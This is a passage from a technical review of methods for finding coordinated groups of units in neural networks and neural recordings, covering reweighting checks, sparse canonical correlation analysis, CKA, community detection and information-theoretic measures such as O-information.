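cov(d_i d_j, x_i) = (1 − 2p_i) cov(x_i, x_j)

The product of two correlated inputs is therefore correlated with each input, so a direct model can use the single inputs as a substitute for the product. The factor 1 − 2p_i is close to 1 for rare inputs. It is 0.97 for the median neuron in the CA1 recordings and 0.996 for an SAE feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens. Xu's median split makes the factor zero, which prevents this substitution for pairs of attention heads. Most pairs of SAE features are nearly uncorrelated, so theSAE results are not much affected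 overall, but members of a coordinated group may well be correlated enough for it to matter.

### The reweighting check

Cross-validation does not detect absorption, because the held-out data contain the same correlations among inputs. Safaai and Sabatini propose changing those correlations while keeping the output's response fixed. The procedure for three inputs is as follows.

1. List the eight on/off states of the inputs and estimate the probability that the output fires in each.
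2. Keep these eight probabilities fixed, and assign new weights to the states. *Empirical* weights are the observed frequencies. *Product* weights keep each input's firing rate but make the inputs independent. *Balanced* weights give every state one eighth.
3. Refit the direct model under each set of weights and compute F = (S0 − S1) / (S0 − S8). S0 is the uncertainty about the output without any inputs, S1 is what remains with the direct model, and S8 is what remains with the full table of eight probabilities.

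If each input has a separate effect, F stays high under all three weightings. A large drop means the direct model's success depended on which states were common.

A simulation with eight inputs in four pairs illustrates such a drop. Each pair raised the odds of firing when exactly one member was on, and both were on only 0.5% of the time. In a pair's three common states, "exactly one is on" is the same as "at least one is on", which a direct model can approximate well. The direct model therefore did well under empirical weights but failed when the state with both on counted as much as the others.

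| Share captured by the direct model | Empirical | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with four pairs | 0.91 | 0.46 | About 0 |
| CA1, median of 776 three-input tables | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

In the CA1 recordings, the direct model captured at least half of the available information in 674 of the 776 tables under empirical weights. Under balanced weights, 324 of those 674 fell below half. When Safaai and Sabatini ran the same analysis on simulated outputs with no interactions, none of the 13,480 tables fell below half, so noise does not explain the result. They had chosen inputs that often fired together with the output, which makes absorption more likely. Without that selection, 259 of 350 tables fell below half. The drops were smaller in recordings from the visual cortex, from 0.60 to 0.51 for responses to natural images, but those tables had only two inputs, which left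 less room for interactions.

A separate check measures interactions directly, as the change in one input's effect on the log odds when another input switches on. In a direct model this change is zero. The largest change in the typical CA1 table was 2.44, about an elevenfold change in one input's odds ratio, compared with a typical value of 0.44 for simulated outputs without interactions. In 673 of the 674 tables, including those whose F had stayed high, the change was larger than such simulations would produce. Nearly all of these tables therefore had interactions, but in about half of them a direct model still captured most of the information under balanced weights.

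Safaai and Sabatini make a strong case that accurate prediction does not rule out interactions but, as they acknowledge, they do not show that interactions dominate. Balanced weights are a severe test because the rarest state in a typical CA1 table occurs only 0.3% of the time, and they count it about 40 times as heavily as its frequency would. Product weights, which they treat as the main and more conservative check, lowered the median only from 0.75 to 0.68. A direct model still describes these neurons well for the inputs they normally receive.

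An analyst could run the same check on an SAE feature and its three strongest neighbours in an Ising model, but it would need a lot of data. Safaai and Sabatini required at least 80 samples of every state in each training set. Three independent features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens would all be on together about 80 times in ten billion tokens. The check is therefore practical only for features that often fire together. It cannot work for features that exclude one another, because some states never occur.

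## Finding linked units in two sets with sparse canonical correlation

The lasso methods and the Ising model describe coordination through links between single units. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, compares two sets of units. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each set such that the two sums are as correlated as possible. Sparse CCA allows only a few units into each sum.

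CCA suits questions about two sets of units, such as the features of two layers, the attention heads and neurons of one layer, or the neurons of two models. The two activation tables must have matching rows. For two layers of one model, a row can be a token. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, so words or whole texts are safer rows. An attention head produces a pattern of attention weights, which the analyst must reduce to one number per row.

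### A group that no pair reveals

Suppose each set has ten units, and each of the twenty units equals 0.3 times a shared driver plus independent noise. The driver and every unit have variance 1, so any two units correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The sum of the ten units in each set has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.09 = 18.1, because the ten units contribute a variance of 1 each and the 90 ordered pairs contribute a covariance of 0.09 each. The covariance between the two sums is 100 × 0.09 = 9, so their correlation is 9 / 18.1, or 0.50. When units are summed, the driver's effect accumulates while the units' noise partly cancels. With 50 units in each set, the correlation would be 0.83.

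Pairwise correlation misses this group if pairs are filtered by strength, because any cut-off above 0.09 discards all 100 cross-pairs. A significance test would report them all, since with 100,000 independent rows a correlation of 0.09 is about 28 standard errors from zero. Partial correlation does worse because dilution reduces each pair's value to 0.03.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the pairwise approach across layers, linking SAE features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B by the Pearson correlation of their activations over a prompt's tokens. It then drops features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text and treats each connected set as a component. For prompts about the word "love" in several languages, the top components matched either the word or the language. Pairwise links are evidently enough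 when features correlate strongly between layers, but they would not connect the twenty units above.

### The objective and its constraints

Let X and Y be the two tables, with p and q columns and every column centred on zero. Let C_XX and C_YY be the covariance matrices within each set and C_XY the matrix of covariances between them. CCA chooses weights u and v to maximise

uᵀ C_XY v, subject to uᵀ C_XX u = 1 and vᵀ C_YY v = 1

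The first expression is the covariance between the sums Xu and Yv. The constraints fix the variance of each sum at 1, so the maximum is a correlation, called the *first canonical correlation*. Each later pair of weights maximises the same expression, but each new sum must also be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own set. The number of pairs is at most the number of units in the smaller set.

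Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the solution as a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions and a strength for each pair. The matrix to decompose is

C_XX^(−1/2) C_XY C_YY^(−1/2)

and its strengths, the singular values, are the canonical correlations. The inverse square roots adjust for correlation within each set. The earlier example of a hidden link shows why this matters. Put unit 1 in one set and units 2 and 3 in the other, with r12 = 0 and r13 = r23 = 0.6. Unit 3 alone correlates with unit 1 at 0.60. CCA combines units 2 and 3 with weights in the ratio −0.56 to 0.94 and reaches 0.75. Unit 2 is uncorrelated with unit 1, but subtracting some of it removes variation in unit 3 that unit 1 does not share.

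The adjustment needs both within-set matrices to be invertible, so it fails on the same tables as direct inversion for partial correlation. With more units than rows, CCA can find perfect correlations in pure noise. Even with plenty of data, ordinary CCA normally gives every unit a nonzero weight, so the weights don't show which units belong to the group.

### The sparse version, step by step

Sparse CCA limits the total size of the weights:

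Σ |u_i| ≤ c1 and Σ |v_j| ≤ c2

As with the lasso, limits on absolute values set many weights to exactly zero. The best-known algorithm, from *A penalized matrix decomposition* (Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie, 2009), also replaces C_XX and C_YY with identity matrices, so the variance constraints become Σ u_i² ≤ 1 and Σ v_j² ≤ 1. Finding the best u is then easy when v is fixed, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between them.

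1. *Start.* Standardise every unit and compute C_XY. Set v to its leading right singular vector, which is the solution without the limits c1 and c2.
2. *Update u.* Compute C_XY v, which gives the covariance of each unit in X with the current sum of units in Y. Move each value towards zero by an amount Δ, set any value smaller than Δ to zero, and rescale the result to length 1. Use Δ = 0 if this already satisfies the limit c1. Otherwise search for the Δ that makes Σ |u_i| equal to c1.
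3. *Update v.* Do the same with C_XYᵀ u and the limit c2.
4. *Repeat* steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

For example, if three units have covariances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 with the other set's sum and Δ is 0.10, the values become 0.40, 0.20 and 0. Rescaling gives weights of 0.89, 0.45 and 0.

The limits roughly control how many units have nonzero weights. Ten equal weights whose squares sum to 1 are each 1/√10, and they add up to √10, or about 3.2. When the limit c1 is active, at least c1² units have nonzero weights. A limit of 1 leaves one unit, and a limit of √p has no effect. Witten and colleagues suggest choosing both limits by a grid search for the highest correlation on held-out rows, or setting them to give groups of a convenient size.

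The algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Witten and colleagues found that it usually gave interpretable results from the recommended starting point, but running it from several others as well is an easy precaution.

### Extracting further groups

To find another group, the algorithm removes the one it has found and starts again. It computes the strength d = uᵀ C_XY v, replaces C_XY with

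C_XY − d u vᵀ

and repeats the four steps. In the example with twenty units, each weight is 1/√10 and d is 0.9. The subtraction takes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from each of the 100 cross-covariances, which leaves nothing of the group.

Real groups rarely disappear so completely. Successive weight vectors are orthogonal without the limits c1 and c2, but Witten and colleagues note that this no longer holds once the limits apply, so the second group may largely repeat the first. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (Wu, Rousseau and colleagues, 2025) shows this in data on gene activity in mouse cells, where many genes were highly correlated. Sums that the Witten algorithm returned as separate components had correlations above 0.90 with each other. An analyst should check the correlation between successive sums before counting them as separate groups.

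Groups of similar strength can also merge. Suppose a second driver links another ten units in each set as strongly as the first driver links its ten. The two canonical correlations are then equal, and any mixture of the two groups also reaches 0.50, so ordinary CCA may spread its weights over all forty units. Sparsity helps because the weights of an equal mixture add up to √20, or about 4.5, and a limit of 3.2 excludes it. But sparse methods can still mix groups. When Witten and colleagues simulated data with two sparse factors, their method recovered combinations of the two.

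### What the identity matrix leaves out

Replacing the within-set covariances with the identity matrix turns CCA into a search for high covariance. In the hidden-link example, unit 2 has no covariance with unit 1, so the Witten algorithm gives unit 2 a weight of zero and finds a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.75.

Redundant units cause a different error. Suppose nine near-identical units each correlate at 0.3 with a target in the other set, and a tenth unit, independent of the nine, correlates with the target at 0.6. The best weighted sum correlates with the target at 0.67. If c1 is loose enough to have no effect, the Witten algorithm weights each unit by its own covariance with the target, so it counts the nine units' shared signal nine times. Its weighted sum correlates with the target at only 0.42, less than the tenth unit alone.

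Strictly, this method is *sparse partial least squares*. Zhuang, Yang and Cordes (2020), in *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, point out that researchers often call it sparse CCA, so readers have to check a paper's constraints to know which method it used. Wells and colleagues compared it with three methods that keep the within-set covariances, using artificial data based on human gut measurements. Sparse partial least squares did significantly worse at both capturing correlation and recovering the true weights.

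However, the covariance objective can help with finding groups. The Witten algorithm would rank the group of twenty units, which has a covariance of 0.9, above an isolated pair with a correlation of 0.6, whereas CCA would put the pair first because it ranks by correlation.

Several methods keep both the sparsity and the adjustment. *Sparse canonical correlation analysis* (2017) adds penalties to the original CCA problem. The problem can have several local solutions, although the method often reached the best one in simulations. Wu and colleagues avoid local solutions by estimating a single p × q matrix B, which combines the weights and canonical correlations of all components. Written in terms of covariances, their method minimises

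½ tr(Bᵀ C_XX B C_YY) − tr(Bᵀ C_XY) + ρ Σ |B_ij|

where ρ is the penalty. An SVD of B then yields the separate components. If both within-set matrices were the identity, B would simply be C_XY with every entry moved towards zero by ρ, which amounts to thresholding the pairwise correlations. The within-set covariances are therefore what make the method more than a pairwise search. Even so, B is entirely zero when ρ is at least as large as the strongest cross-covariance. In the example with twenty units, the group appears only if ρ is below 0.09, and a penalty that low needs enough data to keep chance correlations out.

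Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 400 rows and up to 1,000 units in each set. With 1,000 units per set, it gave usable estimates even for canonical correlations of 0.5, provided that few units were involved. The other methods became inaccurate from about 400 units per set. The simulated groups had at most 15 units in each set, matching the sparse structure that the penalty assumes.

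### Holding a third variable fixed

CCA adjusts for the other units in its two sets, but it does not adjust for anything outside them. If the driver in the example is the language of the text, the canonical correlation of 0.50 reflects language and nothing else. *Partial CCA*, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1969, deals with this by removing the linear effect of a third set of variables, Z, from both tables first. *Partial Wavelet Canonical Coherence for Nonstationary Signals with High Dimensional Confounders* (2026) defines it as the canonical correlation between the two sets of residuals. Equivalently, as *Robust Non-linear Wiener-Granger Causality For Large High-dimensional Data* (2015) shows, one can replace C_XY with

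C_XY − C_XZ C_ZZ⁻¹ C_ZY

and adjust C_XX and C_YY in the same way. With one unit in each set, the result is the absolute value of the ordinary partial correlation.

The canonical correlation in the example falls from 0.50 to zero if Z contains the driver itself, but only to 0.16 if Z contains just a label that correlates with the driver at 0.9. An imperfect stand-in therefore leaves part of the false link here too.

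For a sparse version, the analyst can regress every unit on Z and run ordinary sparse CCA on the residuals. The choice of Z follows the same rules as for partial correlation.

### Which members to trust

When several units are near-duplicates, sparse CCA methods that adjust for within-set covariance tend to select one and drop the rest. Wu and colleagues say their method usually picks the one most strongly associated with the other set, even if all of them belong to the group. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, the choice between them depends largely on sampling error and may reverse in a second sample of text. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a ridge penalty, which favours keeping correlated units together, or choosing one representative of each cluster beforehand. The Witten algorithm is less prone to this problem because near-duplicates have almost the same covariance with the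 other set and so get almost the same weight.

Wells and colleagues found that very different weights can produce nearly the same sums. They recommend looking at each unit's *loading*, its covariance with its own set's sum, which is easier to estimate than its weight. If two near-duplicates have weights of 1 and 0, their loadings are still 1 and 0.99. Ranking units by loading therefore restores the members that the penalty dropped. It may also add units that merely correlate with a member, so the units on the longer list are only candidates.

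Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis on random subsets of texts and report how often each unit appears. *Single-trial cross-area neural population dynamics during long-term skill learning* uses a similar check on ordinary CCA between two motor areas of the brain, comparing the neurons' weights in the full data with those in ten subsamples.

With SAE features, the firing-rate filter has to come first. Two features that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1, and CCA would rank that coincidence above every real group.

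### Evidence from genetics and neuroscience

Genetics provides the clearest check on whether sparse CCA selects the right members. Witten and colleagues analysed 89 breast cancer samples, using the activity of 19,672 genes and DNA copy number at 2,149 sites. Tumours often gain or lose stretches of a chromosome, which should mainly change the activity of genes located there. For each chromosome, they ran the method on its copy-number sites and the genes of all chromosomes. For chromosome 1, it selected 23 genes, all on chromosome 1, although it had no information about location. They report similar results for other chromosomes, and correlations on held-out samples were mostly high. Copy number affects gene activity directly, so this was a favourable case.

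Zhuang and colleagues counted 160 neuroscience studies that used CCA up to December 2019, of which 67 used the ordinary method and 53 a constrained version such as sparse CCA. Recordings usually include few enough neurons for ordinary CCA. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, for example, applies it to 88 to 159 neurons in one visual area and 24 to 37 in another. *Transition from predictable to variable motor cortex and striatal ensemble patterning* computes the correlations on held-out data and compares them with those from 10,000 shuffles of the trials. Such studies show that two areas share activity, but they describe it with sums over all the recorded neurons and do not identify a specific group.

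Sparse CCA can also select groups with only one member. *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs* uses it to relate components of activity in climbing fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum, to variables describing behaviour. Each of the four weighted sums of activity components contained only one component, with a weight of 1 or −1. The result is a list of behavioural variables for each component, much as a penalised regression would give.

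Wu and colleagues used sparse CCA to relate 5,995 correlations between pairs of brain regions to 14 scores for everyday behaviour in 106 people, 65 of whom had an autism diagnosis. They ran several methods on the same data and measured the error between matched sums on people left out of the fitting. The variants of their own method differ in whether the penalty removes single brain connections (row-sparse) or all the connections between two brain networks at once (group-sparse).

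| Method | Median test error | Network connections with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sparse | 1.76 | Dorsal attention with somatomotor, by a small margin |
| Group-sparse | 1.96 | Limbic with dorsal attention and frontoparietal |
| Parkhomenko's sparse CCA | 2.33 | Similar weights across many networks |
| Witten's sparse CCA | 2.48 or 2.81, depending on how they chose the penalty | Default mode with somatomotor only |

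The two variants with the lowest errors ranked different brain networks first, and their ranges of error across the ten test folds overlapped. Wu and colleagues emphasise the limbic result because it agrees with earlier research on autism. That is reasonable, but it means they chose between the lists using outside knowledge rather than the fit to the data. Someone studying unlabelled neurons in a language model would usually have no such knowledge.

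Keeping the within-set covariances did not always improve the held-out correlation either. In the same paper's data on gene activity from 46 brains, half from people with alcohol-use disorder, one version of the Witten algorithm reached a held-out correlation of 0.48. Wu and colleagues' method reached 0.40, though it had a lower squared error.

### SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and CKA

Most uses of CCA on artificial networks measure the overall similarity of two representations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) started this line of work with *SVCCA*, which uses an SVD to keep the main directions of variation in each layer, then runs CCA on those directions and averages the canonical correlations. They used it to follow networks during training and found that layers near the input settled into their final form first.

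A plain average weights every direction equally, including directions that are almost entirely noise. Projection-weighted CCA instead weights each direction by how much of the representation it accounts for. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses this version to compare the layers of speech models with external properties of the speech. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) follows the original procedure to compare a model's final-layer states for the same words in different contexts, reducing each table to ten principal components before running CCA.

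In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google criticised a property that Raghu and colleagues had presented as an advantage. CCA gives the same correlations after any invertible linear remixing of the units in a layer. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs. They proposed *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which in its linear form is

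‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_XX‖ ‖C_YY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, and it was better at matching corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting points.

None of these measures identifies a group of units. CCA scores do not change when the units are remixed, and linear CKA does not change when they are rotated, so neither score can depend on which units are involved. Both scores can also be low when a linked group exists. In the example with twenty units, one canonical correlation is 0.50 and the other nine are zero, so the average is 0.05, and CKA is 0.08. Sparse CCA can identify units because its limits on the weights make the result depend on how the analyst defines the units. For the same reason, it can give different groups for neurons and for SAE features.

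### Use on language models

Very few published studies apply sparse CCA to language model activations. Recent work mostly uses ordinary CCA or extensions of it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends CCA to more than two sets to find directions that a model's layers share. Each row of its data is a concept that the prompts ask about, and the result is a small shared space rather than a list of neurons.

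*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of groups. It takes neurons already identified with repetition or sycophancy in two language models, runs CCA on the inputs both models have seen, and reports the first canonical correlation. It compares this with a baseline of randomly chosen neurons, for which it takes absolute values, which can only raise the baseline and so makes the comparison more cautious. The baseline is essential because two models given the same text will share a good deal of variation whichever neurons one picks. But the paper does not use CCA to find the groups.

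Wu and colleagues provide the nearest example of sparse CCA itself. They encoded newsgroup posts as vectors of 750 numbers with all-mpnet-base-v2, a small language model that represents the meaning of a text. Their second table held weighted frequencies of the most distinctive words. With 3,000 posts and 1,000 words, most components corresponded to one or two topics, and some made finer distinctions. One separated computer hardware from operating systems and graphics, and another separated gun policy from Middle Eastern politics. An older sparse method that also keeps the within-set covariances found similar components but took 100 to nearly 1,000 times as long. The Witten algorithm's components mixed the topics more.

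This is fair evidence that sparse CCA can attach readable labels to directions in a model's output, but it isn't evidence about coordinated units, because Wu and colleagues interpreted only the words in each component, not the positions in the vector. They also did not change the model's activations to test whether the directions matter.

Sparse CCA on two nearby layers will probably find copies of single features before it finds groups. The residual stream carries information forward largely unchanged, so many features have a close counterpart in the next layer, as CircuitLasso's chain of "-self" features in GPT-2 illustrates. The strongest components may then be single features paired with their own copies. An analyst can match these pairs first and subtract from each later feature the part that its earlier counterpart predicts, then run sparse CCA on what remains to look for later features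 that depend on a combination of earlier ones.

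## From pairwise links to groups of three or more

Partial correlation, the Ising model and the marginal measures all produce one number for each pair of units. Forming groups from these numbers is a separate step, and the choices made there can matter as much as the choice of measure. Pairwise numbers can also miss some groups, because three or more units can depend on one another even when every pair of them is independent.

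### Connected components and the cut-off

The simplest rule keeps every link above a cut-off and puts two units in the same group if a chain of links joins them. These groups, the graph's *connected components*, are quick to compute, but their members need not resemble one another. Suppose features 1 and 2 each fire on 10% of tokens, never together, and feature 3 fires exactly when either of them does. Features 1 and 2 each correlate with feature 3 at 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.35 links both to feature 3 and puts all three in one group.

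A single false link can also merge two groups. Two groups of 50 units have 2,500 pairs between them. If each pair independently has a one in a thousand chance of a false link, the chance of at least one is 92%. The graphical lasso doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the same connected components as a cut-off on ordinary correlations.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of how strongly components depend on the cut-off. They studied a network that plans a car's path from a front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They trained a TopK SAE with 384 features on the network's last internal state before it proposes paths, and recorded the features on 106,360 driving scenes. They dropped 125 features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one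 that fired on more than half.

They correlated the on/off records of the remaining 258 features, linked every pair at or above the cut-off, and discarded components with fewer than three features. In the table, purity is the share of a group's 50 most strongly activating scenes that have the same driving instruction.

| Cut-off | Groups | Sizes | Features in a group | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
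| 0.20 | 1 | 238 | 238 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 161 | 100% for every group |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 128 | 96–100% |

At a cut-off of 0.20, chains of weak links join almost all the features into one group. At 0.35, the four groups correspond to slow straight driving, slow left turns, fast straight driving and slow right turns, while 97 features belong to no group. The same four groups remain at 0.40, but they keep only 67% to 85% of their features. Purity can't be used to choose the cut-off, because the merged group also scores 100%. The 50 scenes that activate it most all happen to involve driving straight.

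Gagvani and colleagues also grouped the features by maximising modularity, which needs no cut-off, and 94.3% of features received the same label under both methods. This agreement supports the grouping step, but it doesn't test the correlations that both methods started from.

The researchers then assigned each scene to its most active group and recovered the driving instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive given that always guessing "straight" would score about 78% to 89%, the share of straight scenes implied by the accuracies for the separate instructions (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right). The instruction is also one of the network's inputs, and when the researchers varied the inputs separately, it alone accounted for 26% of the variation in the features. These groups are therefore best understood as sets of features with a common cause.

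### Louvain, Leiden and the resolution setting

*Community detection* looks for groups with more links inside them than one would expect by chance. The usual score is *modularity*:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − γ k_i k_j / 2m), summing over all ordered pairs in the same group

Here A_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, k_i is the total weight of unit i's links, and m is the total weight of all links in the graph. The term k_i k_j / 2m is roughly the expected link weight between the two units in a randomly rewired graph where every unit keeps its total. The *resolution* γ is usually 1, and larger values favour smaller groups.

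No practical algorithm can guarantee the best grouping of a large graph. The *Louvain* algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, finds a good grouping in three steps.

1. Put every unit in a group of its own.
2. Go through the units and move each one to the neighbouring group that raises Q most. Continue until no move raises Q.
3. Treat each group as a single unit, add up the links between groups, and return to step 2. Stop when nothing changes.

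Louvain sometimes returns a group made up of parts with no links between them. The Leiden algorithm, published in 2019, adds a refinement step that prevents this. Both algorithms usually visit the units in random order, so an analyst should run them with several seeds and check that the groups agree.

The resolution γ affects the result much as a cut-off does. Merging groups a and b raises Q when the links between them weigh more than γ K_a K_b / 2m, where K_a and K_b are the total link weights of their members. This threshold falls as the graph gets larger, so maximising modularity can merge small, separate groups in a large graph. Take a graph of 400,000 links of weight 1 that contains two groups of 30 features. Every pair within a group is linked, and one link joins the two groups. Each group has a total link weight of 871, so the threshold at γ = 1 is 871² / 800,000, or 0.95. The single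 link between the groups exceeds this, so maximising modularity merges them, though they are plainly separate. At γ = 2 the threshold doubles to 1.90 and the groups stay separate.

Network scientists call this the *resolution limit*. The constant Potts model avoids it by comparing the links between two groups with γ times the number of possible links between them, so the size of the rest of the graph makes no difference. At γ = 0.1, two groups in an unweighted graph merge only if more than a tenth of the possible links between them exist. The analyst still has to choose γ, and it is sensible to try a range of values and trust the groups that persist across much of it.

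Community detection can add up weak links that a cut-off would discard. In the earlier group of 20 units with a shared driver, a cut-off of 0.1 removed all 190 partial correlations of 0.05, even though they sum to 9.5. An algorithm given all the partial correlations could find the group if the sampling error in each one is well below 0.05.

Maximising modularity will divide almost any graph into groups, even a random one, so the groups mean little until the analyst has compared them with groups from shuffled data.

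### Overlapping groups and negative links

Louvain and Leiden put each unit in exactly one group, but some units belong in two, such as the neuron in the earlier example that responds to both legal vocabulary and negation. One solution is to cluster the links instead of the units. Each link then belongs to one group, and a unit belongs to every group that contains one of its links. Another solution, which takes less computation, is to keep the ordinary groups and report how each unit's link weight divides between them. A unit with 55% of its weight in its own group and 40% in another probably belongs to both.

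The analyst must also decide how to handle negative links. Ordinary modularity assumes no weights are negative, since negative weights can cancel positive ones in a unit's total and make the expected weights meaningless. Signed versions of modularity score positive and negative links separately, rewarding positive links inside a group and penalising negative ones. The table compares the options on two simple cases.

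| Treatment of negative links | Seven features, one per day of the week, that exclude one another | Two sets with positive links inside each and negative links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Seven separate features | Two groups |
| Use absolute values | One group | One group |
| Signed modularity | Seven separate features | Two groups |

Bhalla and colleagues used absolute values in their study of continuous concepts because these suit a search for features that divide up one concept. Absolute values are a poor choice for finding features that fire together. Gagvani and colleagues dropped negative links, so their method could not have found a set of features that fire one at a time.

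In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between units as 1 − |r|, where r is their Pearson correlation, so units correlated at −0.9 are as close as units correlated at 0.9. This is reasonable for the face-image generator they studied, because reversing the sign of one of its 512 internal dimensions would not change what the dimension represents. They also used this distance for the filters of an image classifier, whose activations are never negative. There, the distance can group a filter that detects a pattern with one that is active only when the pattern is absent.

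### Groups from marginal measures

Most published groupings of SAE features start from marginal measures, which take little compute and are the baseline a conditional method has to beat.

The largest example is *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Each input position represents a gene. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE with 4,608 features on each of the 18 layers and computed the pointwise mutual information of feature pairs over about four million positions. Leiden at resolution 1.0 then gave 141 groups ("modules"), 6 to 12 per layer. Many have a recognisable theme. The six in the earliest layer correspond to the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control and the cell's skeleton.

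The 141 modules are a total over layers, so they may include the same biological theme many times. Leiden assigns every unit to some group, so it is close to automatic that the modules cover 96.0% to 99.5% of the features that ever fire, though Kendiukhov considers this coverage significant. The average module has nearly 600 features, which makes it more like a broad topic than a small set of units acting together.

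A second model, scGPT, has fewer than half as many features per layer but nearly as many modules, an average of 6.3 compared with 7.8. Kendiukhov suggests that the number of discoverable biological programmes grows more slowly than the dictionary size. Using the same resolution for both models could also produce this pattern.

The same paper tested whether the features reflect how genes control one another, using data from experiments that suppressed transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off). Only 3 of 48 transcription factors produced a response specific to the genes they regulate, or 5 of 48 when the SAE's training data covered several tissues. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes work together but very little about which gene controls which. The test concerned features, not modules, so it does not show that the modules are wrong, but it does show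 that a dictionary can yield tidy, well-labelled groups while containing little of the underlying mechanism.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, grouped SAE features to predict what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. They used groups because SAEs often split one behaviour across several narrow features. They kept the top 1% of feature pairs by normalised mutual information, ran the Leiden clustering algorithm and dropped groups with fewer than four features, which left 814 groups.

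For each group, the researchers computed how much more its features fired on preferred responses than on rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and found that these differences predicted how the model's own responses changed (R² = 0.9). The groups are evidently useful summaries, but this result is weaker evidence that they are the right groups, since random sets of features might predict the change nearly as well. The researchers also required each effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data. This tests the link between a group and the data, but not whether the same groups would form in each half.

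Another common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of passages that contain both features divided by the number that contain at least one. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used it in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* to link features of a Gemma model on a biology textbook. They kept each feature's strongest links instead of applying one cut-off to the whole graph. This keeps features with generally weak links in the graph, but it also links features that have no real connection to any other.

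Features from the same chapter mostly ended up near one another. The researchers note that the chapter divisions did not determine the layout but had influenced the choice of features, which makes the result less surprising. The index also depends heavily on how common the features are. Two independent features have an index of 0.33 if each appears in half of the passages, but only 0.001 if each appears in 0.2%. Larger passages raise the index even for unrelated features, because each feature then appears in a larger share of them.

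### Dependence that no pair shows

All of these methods build groups out of pairs, so they cannot find a group in which any two units look unrelated. The standard example is parity, where units 1 and 2 are each on half the time, independently, and unit 3 is on when exactly one of them is on (their *exclusive-or*). The three units together show four patterns, each a quarter of the time.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
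|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

Any two of the units determine the third exactly, but every pair is independent because all four combinations of on and off appear once in any two columns. Every correlation is therefore zero. The covariance matrix and its inverse are both diagonal, so every partial correlation is zero too. A pairwise Ising model fitted to these data has no couplings, and canonical correlation analysis finds no correlation between units 1 and 2 on one side and unit 3 on the other.

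Two measures from information theory detect this. Both use entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable's value. *Total correlation*, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960, is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC = H(X1) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1, …, Xn)

It is zero exactly when all the units are independent, so it directly measures coordination as defined in the first section, with nothing held fixed. Computing the same quantity within each value of z and averaging the results gives the version that holds z fixed.

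In the parity example, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is 2 bits, because four patterns are equally likely. Total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Total correlation does not show what kind of dependence a group has. Fernando Rosas and colleagues introduced *O-information* in 2019 to separate *redundancy*, where units repeat the same information, from *synergy*, where information appears only when one considers several units together:

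Ω = (n − 2) H(X1, …, Xn) + Σ [H(Xi) − H(all units except i)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. In the parity example, any two units have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so Ω = 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit.

For three units, the formula reduces to

Ω = I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | X3)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one unit provides about another. O-information for three units is thus the amount of dependence that disappears when the analyst holds the third unit fixed. It is positive when conditioning removes a link and negative when conditioning creates or uncovers one. The table applies both measures to the parity example, to three identical units, and to the two examples from the first section, taking the units in those examples as jointly normal.

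| Three units | Total correlation (bits) | O-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of one fair on/off unit | 2 | +1 |
| Parity | 1 | −1 |
| False link (unit 3 explains the correlation of 1 and 2) | 1.22 | +0.27 |
| Hidden link (1 and 2 are related only given unit 3) | 0.92 | −0.27 |

Like partial correlation, O-information does not distinguish a real hidden link from one that a collider creates. A value of zero is also hard to interpret, because redundancy and synergy can cancel each other out.

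Adding an unrelated unit to a group changes neither measure. This suggests limiting a group by dropping any unit whose removal leaves total correlation the same. In the parity example, removing any one of the three units reduces total correlation from 1 bit to zero, so all three belong in the group.

### How often parity could matter

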